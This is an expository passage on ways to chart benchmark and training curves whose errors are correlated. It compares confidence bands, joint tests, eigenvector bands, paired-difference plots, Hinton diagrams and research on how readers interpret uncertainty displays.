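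To compare two curves, they tentatively call the evidence weak if one band excludes the other curve's estimate, fair if each band excludes the other curve's estimate, and strong if the bands do not overlap. Each condition must hold over a substantial part of the curve. By this standard, 48 random settings per model gave strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 was better than its predecessor at every tuning budget.

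No comparable formula connects the points on a benchmark curve, so the analyst has to estimate V. The tuning-curve bands also cover only the chance variation in which settings are drawn. They treat the validation items as fixed, so they leave out item noise.

### Why the band contains shapes that a joint test rejects

A band sets limits for each point separately, so it includes every curve within those limits, however implausible its pattern of ups and downs. Geometrically, a band for six points is a six-dimensional box, while the curves that pass a joint test form an ellipsoid, which correlations stretch in some directions and flatten in others.

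With the six checkpoints, the sup-t band and the joint test disagree in both directions. A line that runs alternately 2.5 standard errors above and below the points lies inside the band, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 94 (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁸). A line 2.6 standard errors above every point lies just outside the band, but its squared distance is only 10.1 (p = 0.12). This is how the band and the joint test could contradict each other in Freyaldenhoven and Hansen's two economic plots.

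Both methods reject a correct curve only 5% of the time, but they differ in which wrong curves they detect. The band is good at detecting a large error at a single point, while the joint test spreads its sensitivity over every possible pattern of errors. A direct test of the average is better than either at detecting a uniform shift. It puts the second line 3.2 standard errors from the data (p ≈ 0.001), so the band correctly excluded it.

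The mismatch grows with the number of points. For the six checkpoints, at most 12% of the box's volume passes the joint test at the 5% level. For 24 independent estimates, Freyaldenhoven and Hansen calculate that the ellipsoid has about 0.1% of the box's volume. A reader who treats every curve inside a long band as plausible therefore accepts mostly curves that the joint test rejects. The band can also hide a trend. In the earlier example where scores rose by 4 points over six checkpoints, a flat line fits easily inside the sup-t band even though the slope has a p-value of 0.008.

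### Bounds for the average and for a smooth approximation

Freyaldenhoven and Hansen add two displays to the usual chart, and neither aims to contain the whole true curve. Their cumulative bounds are a confidence interval for the average of all the points, drawn as a shaded strip:

$$\bar y\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}V\mathbf 1}}{N}$$

In the simulated example with 36 periods, the strip runs from −0.248 to −0.156, so it excludes zero, unlike the simultaneous band. The true average lies inside such a strip in 95% of data sets, but individual true values can lie well outside it.

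For the six checkpoints, the strip extends 3.2 points on each side of the average, compared with 1.6 if the errors were independent, so it shows the added uncertainty from shared items. But readers seldom want to know the average height of a rising curve. The strip is more useful on a chart of the difference between two training runs, where it shows one run's average advantage over the other.

The restricted bounds surround a smooth approximation to the curve. The analyst specifies a set of candidate shapes in advance, and a formula picks the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity. Freyaldenhoven and Hansen's default set contains constant, linear, quadratic and cubic paths, many smoothed versions of the estimates, and the estimates themselves. The chosen shape has the smallest value of

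$$D^2+d\,\ln N$$

where D² is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the estimates and d is its number of free parameters, or an equivalent number for the smoothed versions. Suppose the six scores that rise by 0.8 points per step lie exactly on a line. The line then scores 0 + 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, and a constant scores 7.0 + 1.8 = 8.8, so the formula prefers the line. The bounds around the chosen shape are wide enough to allow for the fact that the same data selected it.

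When the true path in the simulations was constant, these bounds were less than half as wide as separate 95% intervals and less than a quarter as wide as the sup-t band. They still contained the whole path in nearly 95% of simulations, compared with only 15–20% for the separate intervals. When the true path was jagged and the estimates were noisy, the bounds often failed to contain the path but still covered its smooth approximation, as designed.

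Freyaldenhoven and Hansen argue that policymakers may care more about the smooth approximation. Their argument is less convincing for a training curve, where a sudden jump after a change of data may be the most interesting feature. Smoothing could remove that jump and leave a narrow band around the smoothed curve.

### Bands along an eigenvector

Koch's plot has a forerunner from 1999. Economists often estimate an impulse response, the path that a quantity such as output follows after a shock such as a rise in interest rates. Sims and Zha (1999), in *Error Bands for Impulse Responses*, argued that charts of these paths should supplement separate error bands with measures of uncertainty about shape. Their method splits the covariance matrix into eigenvectors and draws two curves, one on each side of the estimate:

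$$\hat{\mathbf y}\pm z\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,\mathbf w_k$$

Here **w**ₖ is an eigenvector of V, λₖ is its eigenvalue, and z is 1 for a 68% band. If the first eigenvector is a joint shift, one curve runs above the estimate and the other below. If it is a tilt, one curve is steeper than the estimate and the other is flatter, showing what an error in the slope would look like. The Python library statsmodels includes a version of this method that allows lopsided bands and uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue unless the user chooses another.

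Sims and Zha show the component alone, whereas Koch keeps the full error bars and marks the component inside them. The difference matters where a component is zero. In the earlier example of five checkpoints where solved items stay solved, the tilt is zero at the middle checkpoint. Sims and Zha's two curves would cross there, leaving a band with no width, although that score has a standard error of 2.2 points. In Koch's plot, the hatching would disappear at that point but the rest of the bar would remain.

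Koch also starts from the correlation matrix instead of V and subtracts only part of the first eigenvalue. As a result, Koch's shared component for the six equally correlated checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while Sims and Zha's 68% curves lie 1.6 points from the estimate.

The two methods also differ in what their bands represent. Sims and Zha describe the shape of the likelihood, meaning how well different parameter values account for the data, and say that their bands are not classical confidence regions. They object that such regions mix information about a parameter's location with information about the model's fit. For example, the set of straight lines that pass a joint test shrinks as the fit of the best line gets worse, so a tiny set can look like precision when hardly any line fits.

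### Plotting differences between two runs

When readers want to know whether one run is better than another, the clearest chart plots the difference between the two at each step, with a line at zero. The error bars come from the covariance matrix of the item-by-item differences.

Wang compared two SWE-bench Verified runs. The gap between them was indistinguishable from noise when items were resampled separately for each run, 1.7 standard errors when both runs used the same resampled items, and 3.5 standard errors after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

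The size of the last increase follows from Wang's estimate that item noise in the difference is about a sixth of the answer noise. Averaging five checkpoints divides the answer variance by five but leaves the item variance alone, so the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/5+1/36}{1+1/36}}\approx 0.47$$

of its former size. Dividing 1.7 by 0.47 gives 3.6, close to Wang's 3.5. The averaged comparison concerns the mean of five checkpoints, which is reasonable when the models change little between them. And since there is only one run of each kind, even a gap of 3.5 standard errors cannot show that the leading run's recipe would win again with a new seed.

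Wang gives a second example with HumanEval, a programming test of 164 items. For two models that score around 50%, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant if one treats the scores as independent. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing can also remove the correlation between points on the new chart. In the earlier example of a rival curve, where every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.6, the differences have uncorrelated errors of 1.8 points each, so readers can interpret their error bars in the usual way. Errors in real differences are rarely completely uncorrelated, so the analyst should still check their covariance matrix.

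A difference that is not significant may still be large enough to matter. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (Fang and Liebl, 2025) points out that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. It draws a simultaneous band around the estimates and a reference band around zero, which on a benchmark chart might cover differences of less than one point. If the simultaneous band lies entirely outside the reference band, the difference is large enough to matter. To conclude that the runs are practically equal, the analyst needs a different band, which the paper also constructs, to lie entirely inside the reference band.

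### One error bar per model cannot serve every comparison

A chart of differences handles one pair of runs, but leaderboards and benchmark curves let readers compare every pair of points. Wang argues that a single error bar per model cannot support all these comparisons. If models B and B′ give nearly the same answers, and both differ greatly from a baseline A, the difference between B and B′ is much more certain than the difference between A and either of them. A leaderboard that measures every model's error relative to A gives B and B′ long bars, even though the test can measure the difference between them much more precisely.

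With three models, one can still choose bar lengths that give the right standard error for the difference between every pair. If A's differences from B and B′ each have a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between B and B′ has one of 1 point, a bar of 2.9 for A and bars of 0.7 for B and B′ will work, because the squares of any two bars add up to about the squared standard error of the difference. This becomes impossible with a fourth model, A′, that resembles A as closely as B′ resembles B. The squared bars of A and A′ must add up to 1, and so must those of B and B′, for a total of 2. But comparing A with B and A′ with B′ requires the same four squares to add up to 9 + 9 = 18.

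Wang plots each pair of models as a dot, with the difference between their scores on the horizontal axis and the difference's paired standard error on the vertical axis. Each p-value corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and pairs to the right of the line are more significant. A curve of ten checkpoints would give 45 dots, and even if none of the checkpoints truly differed, two or three dots would be expected to pass the 5% line by chance. The chart also no longer shows the order of the checkpoints.

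### Whole curves and the whole matrix

The joint bootstrap already produces simulated curves, and an analyst can draw thirty or so of them as thin lines. The lines run roughly parallel if the errors mostly shift the whole curve together, and some are steeper than others if the errors tilt it. Unlike correlation lines, this display shows relationships between distant points. When the slope is the main interest, drawing the straight line fitted to each simulated curve gives a less cluttered picture.

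Koch draws random curves for the three-point example and finds that they add much more clutter than correlation lines, which give the correlations between neighbours exactly. Freyaldenhoven and Hansen mention a variant from economics, the "shotgun plot" of Inoue and Kilian, which shows only random curves that pass the joint test and so leaves out the implausible shapes that a simultaneous band would contain. Both kinds of plot show a sample of curves, so they would look slightly different with a different sample.

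Only the matrix itself shows all the correlations. Most authors draw it as a grid of colours, with one hue for positive values and another for negative. Koch notes that such grids become useless in black and white or to readers who cannot distinguish the hues. Scales that run from dark to light avoid this problem but make small positive and negative values hard to tell apart. Koch prefers a Hinton diagram, originally a way to display the weights of a neural network. Each cell contains a circle whose area shows the strength of the correlation and whose shade is lighter or darker than the background depending on the sign.

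Benchmark scores gain less from this than physics data do, because nearly all of their correlations are positive. Readers mainly need to compare strengths, and a circle for a correlation of 0.7 is only 18% wider than one for 0.5. For up to about ten points, a table of numbers is easier to read. For longer curves, a dark-to-light scale works well if no correlation is negative. All of these forms show the matrix separately from the curve, and Koch warns that matching cells to pairs of points becomes tedious as the number of points grows.

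### What readers make of these displays

Some experimental evidence supports drawing whole curves. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* (2019) compared several ways of showing a set of predictions to readers. Readers substantially overestimated probabilities when they used summary plots. Overall bias was smallest with a "spaghetti plot" of the individual predictions. People who were less comfortable with numbers made larger errors.

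Research on hurricane maps suggests that readers tend to misread each format in a different way. Some readers take the widening cone of a summary map for a growing storm. Readers of maps with many tracks avoid that error, but may give too much weight to a single track that passes over the place they care about. Readers of a benchmark chart could do the same with one simulated curve that happens to bend upwards.

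Laboratory findings may not apply to people who see charts in the news. Garro and Kinkeldey (2025) began to study this by examining comments on polling articles in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* for signs that readers had noticed or misunderstood the error bands. None of these studies tested how people judge a line against points with correlated errors, so they cannot show whether a component plot, a band or a set of simulated curves would lead to better judgements of fit.

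### Choosing a display

Separate error bars and the significance band need only standard errors. The other displays need item-by-item results or a covariance matrix computed from them.

| Display | Question it answers | Inputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error bars | Is this one score right? | Scores and standard errors | Leaves out all correlations |
| Sup-t band | Where does the whole true curve lie? | Scores and V, or joint bootstrap curves | Contains many shapes that a joint test rejects |
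| Significance band | Does any point contradict this prediction? | Prediction and standard errors computed from it | Insensitive to small, consistent departures |
| Cumulative bounds | How high is the curve on average? | Scores and V | Says nothing about single points or shape |
| Restricted bounds | Which smooth shape approximates the curve? | Scores, V and a list of candidate shapes | Can smooth away a real jump |
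| Sims and Zha's bands | What would the largest joint error look like? | Scores and V | No width where the component is zero |
| Koch's component plot | Does this line depart in the direction of the largest joint error? | Scores and V | Hides all but one or two components |
| Paired-difference plot | Is one run better than the other? | Both runs' results on the same items | Handles one pair of runs at a time |
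| Plot of all pairs | Which differences are significant? | Every model's results on the same items | Loses the order of the points |
| Resampled curves | Which shapes could the errors produce? | Joint bootstrap curves | Clutter, and no p-value |
| Hinton diagram | How strongly is each pair of errors related? | Correlation matrix | Separate from the curve |
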